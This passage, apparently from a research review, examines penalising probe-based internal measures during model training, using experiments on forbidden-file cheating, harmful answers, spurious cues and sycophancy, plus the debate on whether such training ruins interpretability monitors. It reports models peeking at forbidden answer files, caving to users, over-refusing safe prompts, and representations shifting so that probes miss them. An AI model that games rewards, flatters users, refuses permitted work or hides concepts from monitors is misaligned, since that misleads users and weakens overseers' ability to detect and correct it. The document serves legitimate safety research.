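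A solution on attempt $n$ earned 0.8 + 0.2/$n$, so 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second. The researchers took the highest reading of a "forbidden action" direction anywhere in the response and compared it with the other 31 responses to the same problem. They subtracted 0.4 for every standard deviation above the average and added 0.4 for every standard deviation below it. A response that opened the file, solved the problem on the first attempt and had a reading 1.5 standard deviations above average would earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An honest solution on the second attempt, with a reading half a standard deviation below average, would earn 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

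The penalty shrinks when the task rewards in a group are nearly equal, and vanishes when they are identical. If every response in a group opened the file and succeeded at once, nothing would push the model back towards honest work, so the method has to act before the shortcut becomes universal.

Without the penalty, the share of responses that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Penalising the real direction nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. These results are averages over three seeds, and they held whether the scores came from the model itself, with or without gradients passing through them, or from a separate frozen model. Discarding the responses that peeked worked in only one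 of three seeds.

The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with the best move for each stored in another forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary training on Countdown | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.004 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
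| Penalty from the frozen model | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

Part of the rise in honest solutions is automatic, since a puzzle solved by peeking doesn't count as honest. But if the original model had honestly solved every puzzle on which it peeked, its rate of honest solutions would have been only 0.56. The model trained with frozen scores must also have improved in some other way, perhaps by getting better at using tools to work through problems.

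The transfer is the strongest evidence in this experiment that the penalty changed a general tendency, because avoiding one file would not have helped in chess. However, the two environments are very similar. Opening a forbidden file is also easy to log, and no baseline simply deducted reward for each logged access. The experiment therefore shows that an internal score can stop this kind of cheating, but not that the developer needed one. An internal score would be more useful for cheating that leaves no clear record.

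### Penalising harmful answers

In Countdown, the task reward still defined the goal. Fel and colleagues also tried using an internal score as the whole reward, constrained only by a penalty for diverging from a reference model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered to rarely refuse, with one seed per setting. The score came from a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, computed on a frozen copy of the model. Each token was penalised for the harm in the tokens that followed it, with more distant tokens counting less.

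On a standard set of harmful requests, a judge model's harm score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 for both models. This result is biased in the method's favour because the researchers picked the version of each model that scored lowest on those same requests, subject to limits on lost usefulness. But on a second set of requests, not used to pick the versions, the scores were still only 0.01 and 0.03. An earlier method by Libon and colleagues, which lets gradients pass through a probe's score, reached 0.16 and 0.19 under the same limits. Direct preference optimisation with a judge's rankings reached 0.25 on Mistral.

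The models also refused more harmless requests after training. On a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 2% for both models to 20% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. One requirement for selecting a model was that it answer at least 80% of these prompts, which Mistral only just did. On safe prompts not used for selection, the rate rose from 9% to 33% for Mistral and from 11% to 19% for Llama.

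The direction used for the score and how far ahead each token was penalised for harm mattered most when the researchers forced the answer to begin with compliant words, a common way to get round a refusal. Training with a difference-of-means direction then gave harm scores of 0.04 and 0.02, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for trained probes. This fits the distinction between a direction that describes how a concept changes an activation and one that detects the concept best. Penalising each token only for harm in the next few tokens also helped. A penalty for harm up to 100 tokens ahead falls on the whole opening of the answer, including the forced words, so the model learns less about where it should have stopped.

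Longer training made the answers worse while the harm score stayed at 0.01. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, answers to harmful requests became moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer and condemned illegal activity. Mistral now answered only 40% of the safe prompts, and Llama 58%. The probes could still detect harm in both models, so the failure was in the text the models wrote. A frozen scorer gives the same text the same score throughout training, but training can still push the model towards useless text that scores well, such as these monologues. Stopping training earlier or limiting the length of answers would reduce the problem, but the developer has to read the answers to notice it.

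### Truth and the model's belief about it

All of this training assumes that the feature tracks what the developer wants. This is a fairly safe assumption in Countdown, because the feature only has to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones, and the action itself shows which kind it is. The assumption is less safe when the feature has to track truth, because a model can be wrong without any internal sign of doubt. Prasad and colleagues interpret their probes as reading the model's belief about a claim. They argue that belief can stand in for truth if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims rated 70% likely to be false are false. They found that it was roughly calibrated on average, but there could still be a class of false claims that the model believes as firmly as true ones.

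There is evidence for such a class. A model can use its association between Barack Obama and Chicago to state correctly that he lived there, or wrongly that he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated errors of this kind from plain guesses. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked attention to the subject's name. They counted an error as driven by association if the blocking changed that prediction more than it changed correct predictions on average.

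For LLaMA, the detectors reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors driven by association, where the activations closely resembled those for correct answers. Training was also less effective on errors driven by association. When a model was trained to answer what it knew and refuse where it would have guessed, it refused in 82% of the cases where it would have guessed. For errors driven by association, the refusal rate was 33%.

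These errors made up about 16% of LLaMA's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects, which are probably the ones users ask about most. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on web-checked verdicts, so the labels mark whether a claim is true rather than whether the model believes it, but a probe can still only use what the activations contain. Their monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and if Gemma's errors resemble LLaMA's, many of those it missed were probably confident associations. Rewarding a model for repairing flagged claims does little to reduce the errors that probes miss.

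What a feature represents can also depend on the role a model is playing. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replayed a written conversation to a Gemma model, where the model's part ended with a claim to be a god. The direction that separates true from false answers stayed about the same for general questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that true answers read as false. A developer who checked the direction only on general questions would have missed the reversal.

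*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found similar failures when a model was playing a persona and the researchers supplied its words. One detector scored 0.982 on text that Gemma 3 27B wrote itself but 0.201 on supplied text. This may matter for a frozen scorer, which always reads text that another model wrote. The paper's own probe, however, avoided the failure, scoring 0.900 or above on all three models tested.

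A model can also behave with hostility without showing the dishonest intent that a probe is trained to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two versions of Gemma 3 4B that were hostile in 100% and 95% of the intended situations. A probe for dishonest intent flagged one version, the "liar", every time and never flagged the other, the "fanatic". It flagged the original model 38% of the time, so the fanatic appeared more honest than the original. A penalty based on this probe would discourage the liar's hostility but not the fanatic's.

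## Penalising what a model's decisions depend on

Suppose a company uses a language model to score résumés. The model will probably recognise an applicant's gender from names and pronouns, and it may need to, for example to address a letter correctly. But gender must not affect the score. An expression penalty can't enforce this, because the score is only a number and expresses nothing about gender. The company needs to limit reliance, meaning how much the score would change if only the applicant's gender changed.

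An auditor could test whether a model's résumé scores depend on gender by editing the names and pronouns and scoring the résumé again. This is harder for concepts that no simple edit can change, such as the tone of an argument. If a direction in the model's activations represents the concept, the auditor can edit the activations along that direction instead and measure how much the score changes. Training can then reduce that change.

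A developer could instead erase gender from the activations so that later layers can't use it. This is stricter than the company needs. The model might then get the pronouns in its letter wrong, and the developer could no longer detect gender at that layer. A reliance penalty lets the model represent gender as long as its decision doesn't depend on it.

### The penalty

The developer first picks a layer. The layers up to that point turn a résumé into an activation $h$, and the remaining layers turn $h$ into a score $f(h)$. If $v$ is the direction for gender, with length 1, an attribution $\nu(h, v)$ measures how much the score depends on the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Fel and colleagues penalise its average square over the training examples:

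$$\omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(h, v)^2\right].$$

Squaring prevents a résumé that gains from the applicant's gender from cancelling out one that loses. Three of the attributions they tested are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & \nabla f(h)\cdot v \\
\text{gradient times input:}\quad & (\nabla f(h)\cdot v)\,(h\cdot v) \\
\text{swap:}\quad & f\big(h - (h\cdot v)v + (\tilde h\cdot v)v\big) - f(h).
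\end{aligned}
$$

The gradient version measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves along the concept's direction. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the concept's reading in the example, so a résumé with a reading near zero adds little to the penalty. The swap version replaces the reading with that of another applicant, whose activation is $\tilde h$, and measures how much the score changes. This tests a change as large as the differences between real applicants, while the gradient describes only very small changes.

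The first penalties of this kind used gradients with respect to the input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used them to control which parts of the input a classifier relied on when the training data did not determine this. For images, someone has to mark the irrelevant pixels, which is impossible if the unwanted cue is the brightness of the whole picture. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) solved this by penalising the squared gradient along a concept's direction in a layer's activations. This method only needs each image to be labelled for whether the cue is present.

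### A linear example

Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $f(h) = w \cdot h$, and the gender direction is $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). One applicant's activation is (5, 5), so its reading along $v$ is 7, and another applicant's reading is 2. Replacing the first reading with the second means subtracting (7 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) from the first activation, which leaves (2, 1). The table compares two possible sets of weights.

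| Weights | Score before the swap | Score after the swap | Gradient | Gradient times input | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 15 | 5 | 2 | 14 | −10 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the linear case, every attribution is $w \cdot v$ times a factor that doesn't involve the weights. The factor is 1 for the gradient, the reading for gradient times input, and the difference between the two readings for the swap. As long as readings vary between applicants, each penalty is zero only if the weights are perpendicular to the direction ($w \cdot v = 0$).

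Fel and colleagues also prove that the penalty can leave task performance unchanged. If some weights perpendicular to $v$ achieve the lowest possible task loss, then for any positive $\lambda$ the best solutions of the penalised objective are exactly those weights. The penalty then only selects among solutions with equal task loss. If every solution with the lowest task loss uses the concept, $\lambda$ determines how much task performance the developer gives up.

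This guarantee holds for the direction the developer supplies, which is an estimate. If the estimate is 10 degrees off, weights perpendicular to it can have sin 10°, or about 17%, of their length along the true direction. The weights (4, −3) have length 5, so the score would still change by about 0.87 for every unit of the true concept, even though the penalty is zero.

### Birds on the wrong background

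Waterbirds is a standard test in which a classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. Fel and colleagues built a version whose 2,066 training images all show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a model can classify every one correctly from the background alone. The test set shows each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. The researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

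The labels don't determine which cue the model should use, so that information has to come from another source. The researchers placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and subtracted the mean activation for one background from the mean for the other, without using the birds' classes. They then trained all the weights of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Averaged over three seeds, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with penalties at the last layer. With penalties at a middle layer, it ranged from 85.9% for gradient times input to 93.8% for the swap.

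When the researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only the layers after it, erasing the background worked about as well as penalising reliance on it. The penalty therefore had a clear advantage in accuracy only at the middle layer of the trainable model. Unlike erasure, the penalty also means the background can remain readable.

A trainable model can also get around the penalty. When the penalty stayed fixed along the original direction, DINOv2 began to represent the background along a different one, so the researchers recomputed the direction every 100 steps. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, worries that such regular refitting could teach models to form representations that are hard to probe. Gradient times input has a further weakness. The earlier layers control the reading $h \cdot v$, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking that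 reading, which amounts to erasure. Blocking the gradient through $h \cdot v$ prevents this.

The developer can also apply the penalty only in certain contexts. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise golf balls by relying on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise. They used sparse-autoencoder features to detect each context. On pictures with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the classifier's score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%. A developer could similarly train a résumé screener to ignore a gap in employment if the applicant mentions parental leave.

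### A good detector can be a bad direction to penalise

In the earlier example of a concept that adds 1 to the first of two entries while a disturbance shifts both, the difference of means was (1, 0) and the best probe had weights (1, −1). If the developer penalises the probe's direction, a readout with weights (1, 1) is not penalised, because it is perpendicular to that direction, even though its score rises by 1 whenever the concept appears. A readout with weights (0, 1) is penalised, although the concept does not affect its score. Penalising the difference of means correctly penalises the first readout and not the second. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), attribute the problem to such disturbances, which the weights of linear classifiers account for to separate examples better.

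The effect is large in real networks. Dreyer and colleagues added artificial cues to images, such as a timestamp or extra brightness, measured how the activations moved, and compared this true direction with several estimates. Estimates based on the correlation between activations and labels, which for yes-or-no labels are the same as the difference of means, had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true direction. Estimates from trained classifiers were below 0.6. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, so up to 44% of the weights' length could still act on the concept. At 0.6, the angle is 53 degrees and the figure is 80%.

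On Waterbirds, with DINOv2 frozen and the gradient-times-input penalty, Fel and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with a logistic probe. They also tested a whole family of directions. For a direction $u$, let $R^2(u)$ be the squared correlation between the reading along $u$ and the concept, and let $V(u)$ be the variance of that reading. Each member of the family maximises

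$$R^2(u)\,V(u)^{\gamma}$$

for some value of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ only detection counts, and the result is a least-squares probe. At $\gamma = 1$ it is the difference of means. As $\gamma$ grows, the direction turns towards the one along which activations vary most, whatever the cause.

Accuracy was only 61% to 63% at $\gamma = 0$. It was highest for values between 1 and 2, then declined. The least-squares probe can choose a direction along which activations barely move, if that small movement closely tracks the background. The classifier can then avoid the penalty by using other directions in which the background has a larger effect. When $\gamma$ is very high, the penalty restricts variation unrelated to the background.

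### Letting an AI agent choose the shortcuts

The researchers knew the Waterbirds shortcut in advance. They also used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to test whether an AI agent could find a shortcut. The task was to recognise a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the drain.

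The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a medical image model and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups of patients. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at the five images that most activated each feature and scored how spurious the feature was. One version of the prompt explained the problem with drains, while the other didn't mention drains and asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung. With the second version, Claude also picked out heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image, and image borders.

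The researchers used the selected features to sort images into those with and without spurious cues, and built directions from the differences between the two groups. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Penalties based on the agent's choices matched or exceeded 56.0% in several cases. The penalties worked best with eight directions instead of one, probably because drains vary in position and orientation, and because other cues accompany the disease.

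The process was only partly automatic, because the agent's directions came from 600 images that the researchers had already balanced for drains, and the researchers used labelled validation images to choose the settings. Each test group had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The classifier's worst-group accuracy of 56% is also still far too low for hospital use.

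### Sycophancy that no training example contains

Data can also teach a model an unwanted habit without containing any examples of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, replied to each correct answer with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?", and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For Ai2's OLMo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training with DPO.

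About half of the preference pairs came from two "teacher" models. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. DPO learns from the gap between the two responses, and with these pairs the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y)}{p_{\text{small}}(y)},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a teacher gives to response $y$. This reward favours whatever the large model does more often than the small one, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the rate was 35%. When they reversed the labels, it was 0.6%. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

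The responses appear to contain little sycophancy. Only 4% of the dataset consists of multi-turn conversations, and a text search found 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the responses, it found sycophancy in less than 1% of the pairs, more often in the rejected response than in the chosen one.

Data filtering fails to remove sycophancy because every pair seems to contribute a little to it. A filter ranks the pairs and removes the worst, which works when a small number of pairs cause most of the effect. This was partly true of the harmful compliance that Ai2 described in the same dataset. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs, but sycophancy barely changed, even though the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour after 30,000 removals. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs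 from the two teachers were enough to produce the full effect, so a filter would have to discard most of the dataset.

Fel and colleagues left the data unchanged and penalised any reliance of the preference margin (the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the DPO loss) on a direction for sycophancy. To find that direction, they compared activations on replies that give in to a challenge with activations on replies that hold firm, then tested the candidates by steering. Adding or subtracting the best one made the model give in as much as 90% of the time or not at all, while a random direction lowered the rate only to 43%. But the words in the preference data that most strongly activated the best direction looked no more sycophantic than those for a random direction, so a direction that controls a behaviour may not help anyone find its source in the data.

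With the gradient-times-input penalty, OLMo 3 7B stayed close to its original level of sycophancy, and its average score on six benchmarks matched that of ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. Copying the weights of five consecutive layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model achieved about 75% of the reduction in sycophancy without lowering the benchmark scores.

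Most of the alternatives, including filtering, inoculation prompting and subtracting an internal score from the reward, did no better than lowering the learning rate. A lower learning rate reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. Preventative steering had moderate success. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier used a probe-based penalty against sycophancy, in work announced by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024).

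The swap penalty failed too, although in the linear case it has the same solutions as gradient times input. Fel and colleagues suspect that the failed methods need some visible trace of the behaviour in the data. This could explain why the swap failed. Under the two formulas, if all responses have similar readings for sycophancy, exchanging the readings changes almost nothing, whereas gradient times input can still be large if the readings are far from zero. But this doesn't explain why a penalty that adds random noise along the direction also failed. The choice of penalty mattered, and a developer may have to find the right one by trial and error.

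A simpler remedy needs no internal measurements. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by letting a judge pick responses from a large pool of models. Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data came from such a pool, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When the researchers regenerated its data with the two Qwen teachers, its sycophancy more than doubled. Because Fel and colleagues kept the original data, their results don't show whether a reliance penalty is better than changing the teachers.

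### Concepts without one direction or one definition

Penalising a single direction is sometimes not enough. If a model represented the days of the week as points on a circle, the difference between Monday and Thursday would give only one of the circle's two directions, and a model penalised for using that one could still use the other. The developer can add together penalties for several directions, as in the X-ray experiment, but each extra penalty may also remove information the task needs.

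Penalising sycophancy has a similar problem. Earlier studies that Blank and colleagues cite found that agreement and flattery occupy independent directions, so a penalty on agreement may not affect flattery. The experiments on OLMo measured only agreement, so they don't show whether flattery changed.

Other concepts have no agreed definition. One of the 11 challenges is that an expert in the field says the model's answer is definitely wrong. Some people would call giving in to this sycophantic, and others would call it reasonable. The measure counts every switch from a correct answer as a failure and ignores cases where the model's first answer was wrong, so a model that refused all corrections, including justified ones, would get a perfect score. The X-ray agents also disagreed about what counts as spurious. They selected 24 features under one prompt and 38 under the other, with only 18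 in common.

The examples used to estimate a gender direction determine what the penalty treats as gender, whether or not the developer intends this. If the résumés labelled as women's include more nurses, the difference of means will reflect nursing as well as gender, and the penalty will train the screener to undervalue nursing experience. The developer can prevent this by balancing the examples by occupation. But even a screener that ignores a clean gender direction can still mark down career breaks, which may be more common among women. Whether that counts as relying on gender depends on what the company means by fairness.

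## Whether training on an internal measure ruins the measure

A developer penalises an internal score during training to reduce the behaviour it is meant to detect. The main objection to all such methods is that training can lower the score while the behaviour stays. The developer then still has the problem but no longer has a probe that reveals it.

### The objection, step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the objection in one line in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz turned it into a rule in 2025, calling such training "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, and keep every tool that analyses how the model reached that output for finding out when it misbehaves. The argument has four steps:

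1. The measure is imperfect, so some unwanted behaviour gets a low score.
2. The optimiser works only from the score, so it favours any change that lowers it. The change may improve the behaviour or make the probe miss it.
3. Hiding the behaviour may take a smaller change to the weights than giving it up, especially if the task rewards the behaviour.
4. The developer relied on the measure to notice misbehaviour, so they lose oversight when it fails.

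In his own version of the argument, Yudkowsky predicts that training produces both some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Nobody in the debate claims that probes are perfect, so the disagreement is about the other three steps.

### Whether training changes what the probe reads

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the whole argument as it applies to language models, except if interpretability became thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he points out that the second step assumes training changes the same representations that the probe reads, and he thinks the human brain is built differently.

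His example is compassion. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside their learned model of the world. On his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions fail and desires in response to reward. A reward computed from beliefs therefore changes only the desires, and no gradient pushes the beliefs into a form the reward system misreads.

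Byrnes later added a correction about a system that already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off an alarm and one that doesn't. The reward would not create the second plan, but would reinforce it if the system happened to try it. The separation therefore removes the most direct way of ruining the measure but leaves a slower one. It is also unclear how to build this separation into a language model. Commenters on the post suggested applying the reward only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights.

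### Whether hiding is easier than reforming

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disputes the third step. Gradient descent usually takes the easiest route to a lower loss. If a model can do well at its task only by getting around the penalty, the penalty has to be very robust. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, the penalty only has to outweigh the advantage of the unwanted way. The bird classifier had an acceptable way, because the birds themselves predicted the labels as well as the backgrounds did.

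*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that whether training ruins a measure also depends on how the optimiser uses the score. Suppose a model writes 32 responses, half of which cheat, and a fairly accurate probe scores them for cheating. Nearly all the low-scoring responses will be honest, so using the score only as a reward mostly reinforces honesty. If gradients flow through the score, training can also lower it by shifting the activations slightly away from the one direction the probe reads, which is much easier than changing a behaviour that depends on many parts of the model.

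The argument about rewards works best if honest responses earn as much reward as cheating. Suppose 16 of 32 responses cheat, the probe catches 15 of those, and training reinforces the other 17 responses. If these all earn the same task reward, cheating falls from 50% of responses to about 6%. But suppose cheating always solves the task, honest work succeeds half the time, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of response by its average reward. The ratio of honest responses to undetected cheating then falls from 16:1 to 1:1 in four rounds, and after that undetected cheating is more common.

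The post concedes that its reasoning would probably fail for a superintelligent model that was actively working out how to defeat the probe. One commenter on Nanda's post makes the opposite prediction, that training on rewards would do more damage than training with gradients through a probe. The commenter expects rewards to teach the model to avoid many probes, whereas gradients through one probe would probably break only that one.

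### Whether there is a working test to lose

Nanda also questions the fourth step, because he doesn't think anyone has shown that interpretability is a useful test of a finished model. He knows of no lie detector he trusts. Developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internal measures differently.

A commenter replied that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then the internals behind it, while a developer who trains on the internals has nothing further back to check. Nanda answered that there are many tools for examining internals. Nonlinear probes may still work if linear ones break, and a probe for one concept may still work after training against a probe for another.

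This disagreement was behind the criticism of Goodfire. The critics believed that the company planned to charge frontier developers for help with training on internals, which would ruin a test that everyone needs. One of them asked how else its investors could expect to earn more than $1.2 billion in future profits. Nanda doubted that this was the plan. He counted about five possible customers, all able to do the work themselves, and didn't expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million. The agreement with OpenAI, nine months later, covers analysing internals but doesn't mention training on them, so it didn't settle whether the critics were right about the plan.

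Another commenter predicted that companies will use any helpful technique until somebody proves it damages monitoring. Nanda thought such damage would be easy to demonstrate if it occurred, and called for experiments. The most detailed experiments so far are by Fel and colleagues. They work at Goodfire and so have a stake in the results, but they also report several failures.

### Five levels of monitoring

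If a probe stops working after training, the model may have stopped representing the concept, or may now represent it in a different form. Fel and colleagues distinguish these cases by testing a series of monitors, each allowed to differ more from the original than the one before.

| Level | Monitor tested after training | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The existing monitor still works |
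| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A linear probe can still read the concept there |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still contains the concept, possibly in a form that linear probes miss |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | The concept is readable somewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept is detectable in the text or image, but not necessarily in the trained model |

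The monitors at levels 2 to 4 are refitted, meaning that the developer trains them afresh on the model as it is after training.

### How a concept escapes a probe

The concept can move to a new direction. Fel and colleagues show why with a small linear network. An encoder turns a wanted feature $x_c$ and an unwanted feature $x_u$ into an activation, a fixed step $P$ deletes the direction that represents $x_u$, and a last layer with weights $w$ makes the prediction. If $W_u$ is the list of weights with which the encoder writes $x_u$ into the activation, each training step changes it in proportion to

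$$-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u],$$

where $\delta$ is the prediction minus the target.

Suppose the target is $x_c + x_u$, the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder writes $x_c into the first entry and $x_u$ into the second. The last layer has weights $w = (1, 1)$. Once $P$ deletes the second entry, the prediction is $x_c$, so the error $\delta$ (prediction minus target) is $-x_u$ and the average of $\delta x_u$ is −1. $Pw$ is (1, 0), so the change is in the direction (1, 0), and the encoder starts writing $x_u$ into the first entry. After a step of size 0.1, that entry holds $x_c + 0.1x_u$. Training continues until the prediction is right again, and the first entry then holds both features.

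Training puts pressure on the model to rebuild $x_u$ in proportion to how well the feature would correct the model's remaining errors. If the feature wouldn't help with the task, the pressure is zero. This supports Nanda's point, because training puts less pressure on a model to restore the concept if the model can already do the task in an acceptable way.

The concept can also disappear, as it did on the bird images when Fel and colleagues applied certain penalties to the last layer of the trainable DINOv2 model. With the gradient-times-input penalty, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged, and even a new nonlinear probe failed to detect the background. Because that probe was more powerful than the classifier's own final layers, those layers probably couldn't use the background either. The original probe's AUROC stayed near 1.0 with the plain gradient penalty, and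 between 0.98 and 1.0 with every reliance penalty applied at a middle layer.

Finally, the concept can stay in a form that linear probes miss. Suppose that when the concept is present, an activation is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and when it is absent, either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and no linear probe can separate the two cases. But for entries $a$ and $b$, the quantity

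$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|a+b| - |a-b|\big)$$

is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. An ordinary network layer can compute absolute values, so the next layer can make the concept linearly readable again.

Fel and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could still detect a concept that linear probes missed after they used LEACE, an existing erasure method that makes the average activations with and without a concept equal. At a middle layer of DINOv2, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for the background and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. A developer who tested only linear probes at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the background.

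### Whether refitting during training makes this worse

Nanda worries more about regularly recomputing the direction, as in the bird experiment, than about training against a fixed probe, because recomputing trains against the concept being readable at all, not just against one direction. A commenter objected that a model that has moved a concept to a new linear direction once may keep doing so, in which case recomputing the direction would continue to work.

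Fel and colleagues found that the way a small network represented a concept depended on how often they deleted the concept's direction during training. When they made deletions at regular intervals of 20 or more steps, the network rebuilt a linear representation each time, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of the variation in the concept. With intervals of 10 or fewer steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy just after a deletion was 0.80, above the 0.65 it could have reached without the concept, so it was still using the concept.

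The result comes from one seed, and the experiment used deletion, which is harsher than a penalty. When researchers trained a real language model against harmful answers, as described below, they refitted a probe after every update, and new linear probes still worked.

### Readings after training language models

The table gives the results for the probe the researchers fitted before training. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

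| Experiment | Original probe before | After training with gradients through the measure | After training with the score only as a reward | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Sycophancy, AUROC | 0.981 | 0.931 | not tested this way | 1.0 |

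In all of these Countdown runs, the model had almost stopped opening the forbidden file. Training with gradients flowing through the score therefore improved the behaviour but also broke the probe, as Yudkowsky predicted. The researchers could detect the improvement without relying on the broken probe because the environment recorded every file the model opened.

The sycophancy figures come from the reliance penalty, whose gradients don't flow through a detector's score. This may explain why the original probe lost so little.

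Fel and colleagues isolated the effect of sending gradients through a probe in a further test on harmful answers. They trained Mistral and Llama with a loss computed on a frozen copy of each model, then repeated the training with an added penalty whose gradients flowed through a probe on the trained model's own activations. With the penalty, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 for Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 for Llama.

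A longer run damaged the original probe more. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, its AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The penalty acted on the nineteenth layer, but original probes had become less accurate from about the sixth layer onwards, so switching to an old probe at another layer would not have helped much. New linear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear ones scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a model trained without the penalty.

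The penalty was misleading in that run. Training made the activations larger, and the code ignored tokens whose activations were more than about twice the usual size. The penalty could therefore be low because many tokens had passed that limit, rather than because they looked harmless to the probe.

A probe can also keep working after the model's representation of a concept changes. When Mistral's reward came from a frozen copy of the model, the difference-of-means direction for harm rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still scored 0.84. A probe only needs to keep separating harmful answers from safe ones, so measuring the rotation is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

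These results contradict the commenter who expected rewards to do more damage than gradients. In these models, a probe is much harder to break when training doesn't pass gradients through it, and a new probe usually works after training, which answers two of Nanda's questions. Whether the same holds for other interpretability tools is still unknown.

An important limitation of these readings is that the trained models didn't write the text being tested. For Countdown, the researchers gave them text that the original model had written and tested whether probes could still find the forbidden actions in it. For harmful answers, they used 1,000 answers from an existing dataset. The tests show that a trained model still represents the concept when it reads familiar examples, but not that a probe would catch a new kind of cheating that the model developed during training.

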